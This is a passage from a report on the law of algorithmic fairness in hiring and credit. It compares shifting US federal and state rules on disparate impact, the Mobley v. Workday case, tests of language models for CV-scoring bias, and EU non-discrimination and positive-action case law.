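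The city had neither. Weighting the written and oral exams differently would have let the city consider Black candidates for the open posts, but the city could not show that the different weighting was equally valid or that the existing one was arbitrary. The city could also have interpreted its limit on eligible candidates more loosely, but the Court said this would itself have been an illegal adjustment of scores by race.

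Timing mattered to the Court, which allowed employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. It did not criticise the consultants for trying to do this. Ten years earlier, a federal appeals court had rejected a suit by white and Latino officers against Nassau County, New York, which had redesigned its police entrance exam to reduce the harm to minority candidates. These decisions suggest that an employer is much safer comparing models before anyone applies than replacing one after seeing whom it selected.

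### Affirmative action or ordinary repair

Ho and Xiang, writing mainly about government, expect courts to treat most fairness corrections as affirmative action. Their main comparison is *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), in which the Supreme Court struck down a University of Michigan admissions system that gave minority applicants 20 extra points out of 150. Setting a lower cut-off for one group works the same way. Using race only during training looks safer, but a court might still object if it concluded that the developer acted for racial reasons.

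Better accuracy does not justify using group membership either. The Supreme Court barred a pension plan from charging women more than men, even though women in that population lived five years longer on average. Ho and Xiang's hiring model, which gives computer science courses a different weight for each group, could be unlawful for the same reason.

Ho and Xiang look for a solution in cases on public contracts, where courts have sometimes allowed explicit racial preferences to remedy discrimination in which the government itself took part. The correction has to match the harm. If the University of Michigan could show that its preference for the children of graduates had put minority applicants at an average disadvantage of 20 points, it would have grounds for adding 20 points to their scores. Duke Power might have met such a test because it had segregated its jobs. An employer whose applicants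 went to unequal schools probably could not, and Ho and Xiang admit that much bias would go uncorrected.

Kim thinks they start with the wrong question. A court should ask whether a correction discriminates at all before asking whether it is justified affirmative action. Suppose supervisors give Black employees lower ratings than equally productive colleagues. A developer who removes those ratings from the training data takes race into account but, in Kim's view, doesn't discriminate against white applicants, because they had no right to benefit from biased ratings. Kim says the same of collecting more data on a neglected group, or of predicting illness instead of cost, as in the hospital study.

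Kim agrees that choosing fixed percentages from each group is probably illegal. The uncertain cases lie in between, particularly software that automatically removes inputs until a gap disappears. Kim would give more protection to a developer who can explain what was wrong with each input. According to Kim, *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020), by Bent, does not make this distinction. It treats any race-aware constraint on a hiring model as disparate treatment, and would defend such a constraint as a voluntary affirmative-action plan.

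Kim also argues that a rejected applicant often can't prove they would have been hired without the correction, because there was no single correct model that would have hired them. The 1,000-place example supports this only in part. A middle-band applicant from A has a 50 per cent chance in the lottery. If the employer favours northerners, A's middle band gets 30 places instead of 150, so A predictably loses 120 places, even though no individual can be sure of having lost one. Kim's argument is much stronger where a correction helps some members of each group and hurts others.

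### The two positions after *Callais*

Ho and Xiang's warning looks more justified after the rulings of 2026 than it did in 2020. Banks and colleagues consider an employer who finds a racial gap, then reweights the data or adopts a slightly less accurate model to narrow it. A court following the reasoning of *Ricci* and *Callais* could rule that either step is racial discrimination. Yet the law may allow a model that reproduces the gap through proxies, because no one has made a racial decision.

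Ho and Xiang's proposed solution is still available in a narrower form. Banks and colleagues read *Callais* as allowing attention to race only to counter intentional discrimination. A public body that bought its model from a vendor will rarely have evidence of such discrimination.

Kim's clearest cases should also survive, because the developer can justify them without mentioning race. An employer may remove a biased rating because it is wrong, and a hospital may predict illness because it wants to treat illness. The cases in the middle of Kim's range are at more risk, because the Office of Legal Counsel objects to any change made to alter the racial balance. But the Supreme Court has not gone that far. In 2024 it declined to hear a challenge to a Virginia school's race-neutral admissions policy, although Justice Alito argued in dissent that such a policy can be discriminatory if its purpose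 is to change the school's racial make-up.

The *Harvard Law Review* chapter, which appeared before *Callais*, reads *Ricci* as protecting people who had already relied on a test. Under that reading, employers could correct a model before using it or change it for future applicants. For now, the safest course for an American employer is to search for alternatives before anyone applies and to record, for each change, a reason that would make sense even if the groups had equal results.

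### When a language model should distinguish between groups

A chatbot answers questions as well as sorting people, and sometimes the correct answer distinguishes between groups. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) makes this point with the example of the American military draft, which applies to men but not to women. A model that has learned never to distinguish between the sexes may get this wrong.

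Wang and colleagues wrote about 16,000 questions covering eight kinds of situation and tested ten language models on them. They separated questions of fact, such as the one about the draft, from questions of value, such as whether calling a Muslim person a terrorist does more harm than calling a girl one. It may do more harm because it repeats a stereotype. They found that existing methods for reducing bias can make models worse at recognising when a difference between groups matters.

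Supporters of equal treatment have no reason to object to the factual part of this, because their principle concerns how a decision-maker treats people, and a chatbot that correctly describes the draft isn't deciding who must serve. They may well dispute the value questions, where the right answer depends partly on how much weight a person gives to a group's position in society. The same chatbot may also have to rank job applicants, so a developer can't simply train it to always notice group membership or always ignore it.

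## What American law requires: proof of intent or proof of effect

A company that sells the same CV-scoring tool to employers across the United States must deal with a ban on disparate treatment and, in many places, a potentially conflicting ban on unjustified disparate impact.

Suppose the tool gives racial group A 500 places and group B 200, as in the 700-place example, with 560 expected successes. An engineer builds an alternative that gives them 450 and 250 places, with 555 expected successes. If an employer in New Jersey keeps the first version, rejected applicants can demand a justification. If the employer switches in order to narrow the gap, the switch would be intentional discrimination under the federal Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 opinion on Title VII. The company could sell both versions, but its customers would then face the same choice.

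Federal agencies have moved towards requiring proof of intent since April 2025. Several states still treat an unjustified disparate effect as unlawful, and some have written that into new rules.

### Federal agencies turn to intent

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", on 23 April 2025. The order directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, according to Retail Consumer Products Law's *FTC Updates* (2026). An executive order binds the agencies but cannot change the statutes that courts apply, so the agencies had to revise their own rules and enforcement plans one by one.

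In December 2025 the Justice Department deleted the parts of its Title VI rules that prohibited unintended discriminatory effects. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, including those at most American hospitals and universities. Private plaintiffs cannot sue over unintended effects under Title VI, because the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that they may sue under it only for intentional discrimination. Other departments have their own Title VI rules, which the change did not repeal.

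The rules on credit changed next. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination by lenders, and regulators had long read it to cover effects as well as intent. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, rejected that reading in a rule of 22 April 2026 (Bradley, *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, 2026). The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. It took effect on 21 July, after a federal opinion on credit law in June had supported the CFPB's position.

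The statute does not mention effects, so the CFPB's reading is plausible, but it changes what a lender has to do. Under the new rule, federal credit law gives little basis for demanding, as Upstart's monitor did, that a lender adopt a slightly less accurate model with smaller racial gaps. A lender may use inputs such as where people shop without having to justify the resulting gap to the CFPB, as long as it did not choose those inputs to disadvantage a protected group.

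The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, followed on 7 August. In its *Disparate Impact Policy Statement*, the FTC announced that it would stop bringing disparate-impact claims "in any context". It had brought them under the credit law and under section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC now believes it never had the power to do either. Section 5 does not mention discrimination, and the FTC argues that the power would have had no clear limit, because almost any policy affects different groups differently.

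The FTC will still pursue lenders that discriminate on purpose. But it also reopened three settlements from the Biden administration and changed what they required of companies, according to Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims*. We can infer little from the vote about how a more divided commission would read the statute, since the FTC had only two members left, both Republicans. President Trump had fired two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and the Supreme Court upheld his power to do so in June 2026.

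The EEOC has proposed withdrawing its decades-old guidelines on hiring tests, but the change is not final. The proposal went to the White House for review in October 2026, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Withdrawal would remove the guidelines' four-fifths rule but leave disparate impact claims under Title VII in place. Employers would have less guidance on how large a gap in selection rates between groups is likely to cause legal trouble.

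### Accuracy as a federal argument against state law

The administration also wants to stop states from setting their own AI rules. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which required the FTC to explain how section 5 might override state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models". Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) notes that the order singled out Colorado's AI law.

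The FTC answered in July 2026 with its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The agency argues that customers expect an AI system to pursue the aims they give it. A company that secretly steers it towards another aim may deceive them, even if it does so to obey a state law. The company may be able to avoid the problem by describing its aims truthfully.

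This argument applies better to a chatbot that gives a false answer to a factual question than to a hiring score. A score is an estimate, and its developer has to choose what to estimate. When the maker of the hospital software changed its target from cost to a mixture of health and cost, the scores changed without becoming less truthful. The FTC would have a stronger case against a vendor that sold the version with 555 expected successes as the most accurate it could build, but the vendor could probably avoid that complaint by including a sentence in its sales documents that disclosed the loss of five successes.

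Another weakness is that a policy statement does not itself override a state law. Courts would have to decide whether obeying the state law forces a company to deceive anyone, and a company that can disclose what it has done will find it hard to prove that it was forced to deceive.

### Suits that agencies cannot stop

American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* points out that neither an agency nor the president can repeal Title VII's disparate-impact provisions. A rejected applicant can therefore still sue an employer over a scoring tool and go through the three steps of proof. The applicant must first file a charge with the EEOC, but can go to court even if the agency doesn't act on it.

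Other federal statutes still allow disparate-impact claims. The Supreme Court has recognised them under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), and under the Fair Housing Act, in a 2015 case against a Texas housing agency. A future administration could revive the agencies' enforcement of these laws, and the deadline for suing over a decision made today may not have passed by then.

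Private suits are a limited check on unjustified effects, however. A worker who proves intentional discrimination under Title VII can seek damages for distress and, from a private employer, punitive damages. Neither is available to a worker who proves only an unjustified effect, though that worker can seek a job, back pay or a change in the practice. Lawyers who work for a share of the award therefore have less reason to take cases about effects, which also need expensive statistical evidence. The federal government used to bring some of these cases without expecting a profit.

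Fourteen state attorneys general, including those of California, New York, Illinois and Washington, said in September 2026 that they would continue to enforce liability for practices with unequal effects. *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, accuses the administration of falsely calling civil rights protections illegal. The attorneys general accept that such a practice may be lawful if, for example, a business has a specific need for it. The guidance creates no new duties, but it warns companies that a change in federal policy does not protect them from a state lawsuit.

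The attorneys general agree with the Office of Legal Counsel that evidence of effects can expose hidden discrimination. Unlike the Office, they also think an unnecessary barrier is wrong even if nobody intended to discriminate.

### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado went further than any other state when Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 on 17 May 2024. The law would have required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education, health care and similar matters, whereas older laws let people sue after discrimination had occurred. Its definition of algorithmic discrimination covered "unlawful differential treatment or impact", so good intentions alone would not satisfy the duty.

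For a hiring tool, reasonable care mostly meant following procedures. The developer had to tell employers about known risks of discrimination and explain how it had evaluated and reduced them. An employer had to run a risk-management programme and assess the tool's impact. A company that followed these procedures would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care. The law did not require equal selection rates.

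The law also exempted AI used for the sole purpose of widening a pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Under this exemption, an employer could have used software to advertise a job to more people from group B.

Polis had doubts from the start and asked the legislature to reduce the burden on companies. On 9 April 2026, xAI (2026), the company that makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law and used these doubts in its case. In its complaint, xAI noted that in May 2025 several leading Colorado politicians had asked for a delay until January 2027, including Phil Weiser, the state attorney general and the defendant in the suit. By the time of the suit, the legislature had already postponed the starting date from February to June 2026.

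The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit later in April, arguing that the law violated the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment. It argued that requiring companies to prevent unintended gaps would push them to make decisions based on race and sex, and that exempting diversity measures allowed discrimination in one direction only.

The objection to the exemption is the stronger of the two. A state that lets companies sort people by race for one purpose has to justify it, and *Callais* leaves little room for a justification based on general historical disadvantage. But the exemption was narrower than the department's phrase "carveout for discriminatory algorithms" suggests. It covered widening the applicant pool, and did not obviously cover setting a lower cut-off for B once people had applied.

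The objection to the duty of care relies on the same claim about incentives as the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does. Nobody can test that claim in Colorado, because the law never took effect.

### A law about notice

On 27 April a federal magistrate judge approved an agreement between xAI and the state. Under the agreement, Weiser would not enforce the law, or any law that replaced it in that session, until 14 days after the court ruled on a request from xAI for a preliminary injunction. The judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional. Lawmakers introduced a replacement on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

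The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the duty of care and the requirements for risk-management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that supported strong state rules.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the new duties, which apply when software "materially influences" an important decision, for instance by ranking applicants. The developer must give employers documentation on the tool's proper uses, its known limits, the kinds of data used to train it, and how a person should review its results. An employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool. An employer that rejects someone has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's part in it. The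 applicant can then correct factual errors in the data and ask a person to reconsider, as far as that is commercially reasonable.

The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and may not simply defer to the score. This could help an applicant from B whose file wrongly shows a two-year gap in employment, but not someone whose file is accurate and whose score is too low, since the right to correction does not cover predictions. The required explanation also would not reveal that the tool selects 50 per cent of A and 20 per cent of B, because each applicant learns about only one decision. Somebody would have to collect the results of 2,000 decisions to see that pattern.

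People in Colorado can still sue over discrimination by AI under the state's existing discrimination laws. The new act divides responsibility between a tool's developer and its user, such as an employer, according to fault. A developer is generally not liable if the employer used the tool in a way the developer never intended. Neither can use a contract to pass on its own liability under the state's discrimination laws, so an employer that buys a faulty tool can't rely on the developer's promise to pay for everything.

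Only the attorney general can enforce the notice duties. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks it can be fixed. His office published draft rules in August 2026 and a revised draft on 6 October, and promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that such a promise is not binding. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations.

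The lawsuit was still pending on 8 October, when Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement remained suspended. Law firms disagree about when the April agreement requires xAI to file its new request. Davis Wright Tremaine put the deadline at 11 June, 28 days after Polis signed the replacement law. According to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026), the 28 days run from the adoption of final rules, which the attorney general must complete by 1 January. Either way, the agreement also covers the replacement law, so the new duties could begin on 1 January before the state is free to enforce them.

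Much of the original complaint may now be moot, as EPIC notes, because the replacement law has no duty to prevent unequal effects, which was the main target of the equal-protection claim. xAI and the Justice Department could still argue that the required notices violate the First Amendment by compelling companies to speak. If they argue only that, no court will decide in this case whether a state may require a developer to take care to prevent unintended discrimination.

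### Texas and New Jersey

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires proof of intent. It forbids developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected class. Under the Act, a disparate impact is "not sufficient by itself to demonstrate an intent to discriminate".

The words "by itself" mean that the selection rates in the two-group example, 50 and 20 per cent, would not establish a violation but could support a case with other evidence of intent, such as an email in which a manager picked the version with the widest gap because it would keep B out. The Texas attorney general would have to find that email, because private plaintiffs cannot sue under the act. However, the act applies directly to developers, and a violation that a company cannot cure may cost it up to $200,000.

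Texas's Labor Code, which covers employment discrimination generally, still allows disparate-impact claims in terms close to those of Title VII. An employer could therefore avoid liability to the attorney general under the AI act but lose to a rejected applicant under the Labor Code on the same facts.

New Jersey adopted rules in December 2025 that take the opposite approach to Texas's AI act. The state's Law Against Discrimination already covered unintended effects, and the rules explain how that applies in employment, housing, lending and other areas, including when an automated tool makes the decision. A neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group is unlawful unless it is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and non-discriminatory interest. Even a necessary practice can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same interest.

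An employer in New Jersey using the 700-place score could rightly point to its accuracy. The applicants would then offer the version with 555 expected successes. The two sides would dispute whether losing five successes out of 560 is a small enough loss for the alternative to count as serving the employer's interest. The rule cannot settle this with a number, so employers won't know in advance how much accuracy they may insist on.

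Mills reports that since 1 October 2026, employers in Connecticut cannot defend against a discrimination claim by saying that an automated system made the decision. They have the same liability as if a human recruiter had made it, so the rule does not settle whether a claimant must prove intent or effect.

### Published ratios in New York City

New York City takes a third approach, requiring employers to publish the gap in outcomes between groups without defining what gap is acceptable. Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results on its website.

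The auditor calculates an impact ratio, the same figure the four-fifths rule uses. The published figures must cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. For a tool that scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

In the two-group example, the median applicant is in the middle band, so only applicants in the high band count as above the median. The high band contains 50 per cent of A and 20 per cent of B, which gives a ratio of 40 per cent. The employer would publish that figure whether it had 700 places or 1,000, although with 1,000 places and a lottery the ratio of selection rates would be 54 per cent. The published figure therefore describes the tool fairly well but may not reflect whom the employer hired.

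The local law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a figure of 40 per cent and carry on. Supporters of equal treatment have less to object to here than in a rule that punishes gaps, since nobody has to change a score. But a rejected applicant might use the published figure in a suit under Title VII or state law, which gives employers a reason to keep their figures private.

Many seem to have done so. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer has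 no such tool, has decided that the law does not apply, or is ignoring it.

The city has done little to find out. It can fine employers up to $1,500 a day for each violation, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. But the state comptroller criticised its enforcement in a December 2025 audit. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

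Researchers have too few reports to estimate how large the gaps in hiring software usually are, and the employers that publish are likely to be those with the least to hide. If a law required every employer to state whether it used a tool, and why it thought the law did or did not apply, it would be much easier to interpret the absence of a report.

### One hiring tool under each law

Most discrimination laws regulate the employer and affect the maker of its software only indirectly. The table shows what a company selling a CV-scoring tool has to do under each law.

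| Law | What the tool's maker must do | Whether an unintended gap can break the law |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII (federal) | No separate duty unless a court treats the maker as the employer's agent, but customers will want evidence that the score predicts job performance | Yes, if the employer cannot justify it or refuses a suitable alternative |
| Colorado's 2024 law (repealed before it took effect) | Take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and disclose its risks | Yes, if the maker failed to take reasonable care |
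| Colorado's replacement (due 1 January 2027) | Document uses, limits, training data and human review; tell employers about major changes; keep records for three years | No, though the state's other discrimination laws still apply |
| Texas AI act | Not build or deploy the tool with intent to discriminate unlawfully | No |
| Texas Labor Code | Usually no direct duty, but customers may need evidence that the tool is job-related | Yes, if the employer cannot justify it |
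| New Jersey rules | Usually no direct duty, but customers may need evidence of necessity and of the alternatives | Yes, if unnecessary or if a less discriminatory alternative exists |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Usually supply the data an independent auditor needs; the employer publishes the results | No, only a missing audit, summary or notice |

A company that wanted to sell one product nationwide would validate the score for each kind of job, test results by group, compare alternatives before release and document everything. These steps would help its customers in New Jersey and satisfy most of Colorado's documentation duties. The records could help the company in a suit based on effects but hurt it in a suit based on intent.

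### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading American case on hiring software is about whether the maker is liable at all. Derek Mobley sued Workday, a company that sells personnel software, in 2023. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports his claim that the company's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. He had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday.

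In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate-impact claims go ahead. She accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had handed part of their screening to it. Mobley still has to prove his case. Without the agency theory, rejected applicants would have to sue hundreds of employers separately, and each employer might have too few applicants to reveal a pattern.

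On 16 May 2025 Judge Lin preliminarily approved a collective action on age discrimination, which let other applicants over 40 join, and more than 15,000 have. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a judge refused to dismiss claims against Workday. The plaintiffs have also asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants alleging discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability.

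Workday asked the judge on 10 November 2026 to reject those classes and break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". More than 11,500 organisations use its software, and each decides which features to switch on and how to set them up. Workday argues that a court would therefore have to examine the company's role one job at a time.

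The plaintiffs challenge three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job advert, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the job, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. A person can belong to the age collective only if Workday's AI "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. The company says there is no evidence that this happened to most of the 15,000.

It also compares the employers named in the plaintiffs' declarations. Of these, 112 had switched on one of the features and nearly 500 had not, yet applicants reported rejection or silence from both groups. Nearly every employer rejects most applicants, so finding rejections in both groups does not show that the features made no difference. Equal rejection rates for people of the same age and qualifications would be good evidence of that.

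Workday's strongest point is that the records the two sides exchanged do not contain applicants' ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. A disparate-impact claim needs a comparison between groups, and here nobody has been able to compare older applicants with younger ones. New York City's audits would not have supplied that comparison either, since they cover race and sex but not age.

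These are all one side's arguments, and Judge Lin has not ruled on them. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, thousands of people would have to pursue their claims individually. An employer could then use a tool that affects millions of applicants while facing only disputes about single rejections.

### Proving effects with an algorithm

Kim and Eisler argue that algorithms make unequal effects easier to prove, despite the trouble in *Mobley*. One good reason to agree is that an expert with access to a scoring tool can score the same 10,000 CVs again with different names in an afternoon, which a plaintiff cannot ask a recruiter to do.

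In an experiment published in 2025 as *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues asked five widely used models to score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers randomly assigned names that signalled an applicant's race and sex, so any systematic difference in scores between groups came from the names, not qualifications.

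The models gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men than to otherwise similar candidates. At a typical cut-off, these differences would change a candidate's chance of selection by about one to three percentage points. The models are old, and newer ones may behave differently, but anyone with access to the newer models can repeat the test.

Differences of that size are very hard to find in an employer's own records. Suppose a tool selects 20 per cent of one group and 18 per cent of another. The ratio is 90 per cent, so the tool passes the four-fifths test. An employer would need about 6,000 applicants from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing the gap from luck, and even then might attribute it to qualifications. In an experiment that assigns names at random, the researcher can create as many applicants as needed and knows that their qualifications do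 not explain the result.

Unlike the two-group example, the CV experiment compares people with the same records, so a lower score for a Black man's name clearly violates equal treatment. But this can happen without anyone intending it, and the measured difference alone would not prove a violation of the Texas AI act. Supporters of equal treatment who care about how people are judged, and not only about motives, have reason to want a stricter law.

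Access is the main obstacle. An and colleagues could test general-purpose models because the companies sell access to the public. A rejected applicant has no such access to an employer's private screening tool, and the employer may have changed its settings since the rejection. An applicant who sues can ask the court to order the vendor to hand over a working copy, but only if the case lasts long enough to reach that stage. A duty to preserve each version of a tool and its settings would help applicants under either standard, since an expert could use the preserved versions to measure effects or to check whether somebody had chosen the version with the larger gap.

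## What European and Canadian law requires

In the United States, federal agencies and several states disagree about whether an unintended gap between groups can be unlawful. The European Union (EU) decided in the 1980s that it can. EU laws forbid direct discrimination almost without exception, as supporters of equal treatment want, and forbid indirect discrimination unless the decision-maker can justify it. Canada relies more heavily on the idea of indirect discrimination, because its Supreme Court judges equality mainly by how a law affects people.

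### Direct and indirect discrimination

Most EU discrimination law consists of directives, which tell each member state what its own law must achieve. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) explains what they cover. At work, they prohibit discrimination based on sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. For goods and services, such as loans, they cover only sex and racial or ethnic origin. None covers income, so a lender may treat poorer applicants worse unless this also disadvantages a protected group.

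A good motive is no defence to direct discrimination, and the law allows few exceptions outside age discrimination. A neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The rule is not necessary if a less discriminatory one would achieve the same aim.

Greece, for example, required every applicant to its police school to be at least 1.70 metres tall. In *Kalliri* (2017), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that because the rule excluded far more women than men, it was indirect sex discrimination unless Greece could justify it.

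The Court has never fixed how large a disadvantage must be to require a justification. *Seymour-Smith* (1999) concerned a British rule that workers needed two years' service to claim compensation for unfair dismissal, which 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women could meet. The Court doubted that the difference was big enough. The women's rate was 89 per cent of the men's, so the rule would also have passed the American four-fifths test. In the 700-place example, B's selection rate is 40 per cent of A's, a gap that would probably be large enough to require a justification.

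A measure that does not worsen existing inequality may need a weaker justification. Advocate General Kokott took this view when advising the Court on Austria's cuts to some large company pensions. Most of the people who lost money were men, which she thought probably reflected men's higher pay.

The distinction between direct and indirect discrimination is important for proxies. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court treated a refusal to hire a pregnant woman as direct sex discrimination, because pregnancy is inseparable from sex. But in *Jyske Finans* (2017), it did not consider country of birth inseparable from ethnic origin, so a lender's extra identity check on customers born outside the EU was not direct discrimination. Amazon's CV model, which marked down graduates of women's colleges, could count as either. Amazon could try to defend the model by its accuracy only if a court called the discrimination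 indirect, and Weerts and colleagues warn that accuracy means little when the records themselves are biased.

A rule can also be unlawful because it ignores relevant differences between people. Mezei and Träger, in *The Digital Equality Turn in the EU*, describe a Bologna court's ruling against the delivery company Deliveroo. The court found it unlawful that Deliveroo's rating system penalised riders for missing work even when they were ill, looking after children or on strike.

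European claimants rarely have access to the data or the model either, but EU law helps them a little. Once a claimant produces enough evidence to suggest discrimination, the employer must disprove it, and a court may count the employer's secrecy as part of that evidence.

### Insurance prices and *Test-Achats*

The EU applies equal treatment very strictly to insurance. A 2004 directive required insurers to charge men and women the same, but let member states keep different prices where accurate statistics showed sex was a determining factor in risk. Two individuals and a consumer organisation, Test-Achats, challenged a Belgian law that relied on this exemption, according to *CJEU*, a case summary by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights.

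On 1 March 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union declared the exemption invalid from 21 December 2012. The court held that an exemption with no end date worked against the directive's purpose, which was to have prices that did not depend on sex, but it did not reject the statistics.

Suppose an insurer's claims average €400 a year for women drivers and €600 for men. With equal numbers of each, a single price would have to be €500 to cover the claims. The ruling stops insurers from charging a careful man more because of other men's accidents, but the average woman pays €100 more than her claims cost. A supporter of equal treatment can accept this, because nobody's price depends on their sex.

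The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) still let insurers use factors that are correlated with sex if they are risk factors in their own right. An insurer may charge more for a car with a powerful engine, even though more men drive such cars. By the same reasoning, a hiring model may use relevant experience but may not add points for sex, even if that would improve its predictions. Ho and Xiang's hypothetical model, which weights computer science courses differently for each group, would probably be unlawful in Europe too.

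### Positive action

EU law allows employers to favour an under-represented group but does not require it, and the Court has interpreted this permission narrowly. If group A in the 1,000-place example were men and group B women, giving all 300 middle-band places to women would resemble a rule that the German state of Bremen had for public jobs. Where women held fewer than half the posts, a woman automatically had priority over an equally qualified man. The Court rejected this rule in *Kalanke* (1995). Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a rule from another German state that allowed the employer to choose the man if his individual circumstances justified it.

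Software that automatically gave the middle-band places to women would therefore be unlawful, but a recruiter could use sex as a tiebreaker after considering each candidate. Demographic parity with 700 places would be harder to defend because it selects 150 middle-band women ahead of high-band men. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the Court rejected a Swedish rule that could favour a less qualified candidate of the under-represented sex. Weerts and colleagues compare lawfully adjusting results by group to walking a tightrope.

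The Court also opposes levelling down. Austria gave members of certain churches a paid holiday on Good Friday, and in *Cresco* (2019) the Court held that until the law changed, an employer had to offer other workers the same benefit and could not take the holiday away from everyone. Software that closes a gap by making the better-off group worse off is hard to reconcile with that ruling, at least where the benefit is not scarce.

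### The argument over bias-preserving metrics

In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that many fairness metrics fit this body of law badly. They read EU law as aiming at substantive equality, which means changing the conditions that keep groups unequal as well as stopping new discrimination. They call a metric "bias preserving" if a model that reproduced the outcomes in its training data without error would always satisfy it, and "bias transforming" if such a model might not.

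Equalised odds is therefore bias preserving, while demographic parity is bias transforming because a perfect model fails it whenever base rates differ. Wachter and colleagues count 13 of the 20 metrics in a 2018 survey as bias preserving.

They object that a developer who uses one of these 13 metrics accepts the records without having to say why. If supervisors had marked 180 good workers in B as failures, a model could satisfy equalised odds by repeating all those mistakes. A court might see the gap in selection rates as evidence of indirect discrimination and ask the employer to justify it. The employer could not do so just by pointing to a metric that assumes the records are correct.

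Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had already argued in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) that software cannot settle what counts as a justification. They observe that European judges decide such questions case by case, and suggest giving judges a consistent set of statistics based on a measure called conditional demographic parity. This measure requires equal selection rates among people who share a characteristic the employer has openly chosen, such as length of employment.

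The result then depends almost entirely on which characteristic a judge accepts. If the judge accepts the score band, the single cut-off for 700 places passes, because everyone in the high band gets a place and nobody else does. The same cut-off fails if the judge accepts no characteristic. The measure is still useful because it requires the employer to name the characteristic and defend it.

More basically, the classification does not test whether the records are biased. If one group has a higher rate of cancer than another, a perfect test will flag a larger share of that group, and nobody should want to correct that. Wachter and colleagues concede that a bias-transforming metric is not automatically the right one, and that courts do not expect perfect parity. They also accept that their argument will not persuade someone who sees nothing wrong with existing inequality.

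Weerts and colleagues doubt that any metric can establish compliance with EU law. The law has several aims, including dignity and access to jobs as well as redistribution, and in some settings it requires only formal equal treatment. The Court rarely relies on statistics, so its rulings give developers no target value. Enforcing a bias-transforming metric may also require the group-specific cut-offs that *Kalanke* makes risky. The demand that developers defend their records therefore has a firmer basis in EU law than the preference for bias-transforming metrics.

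### Checking data under the AI Act

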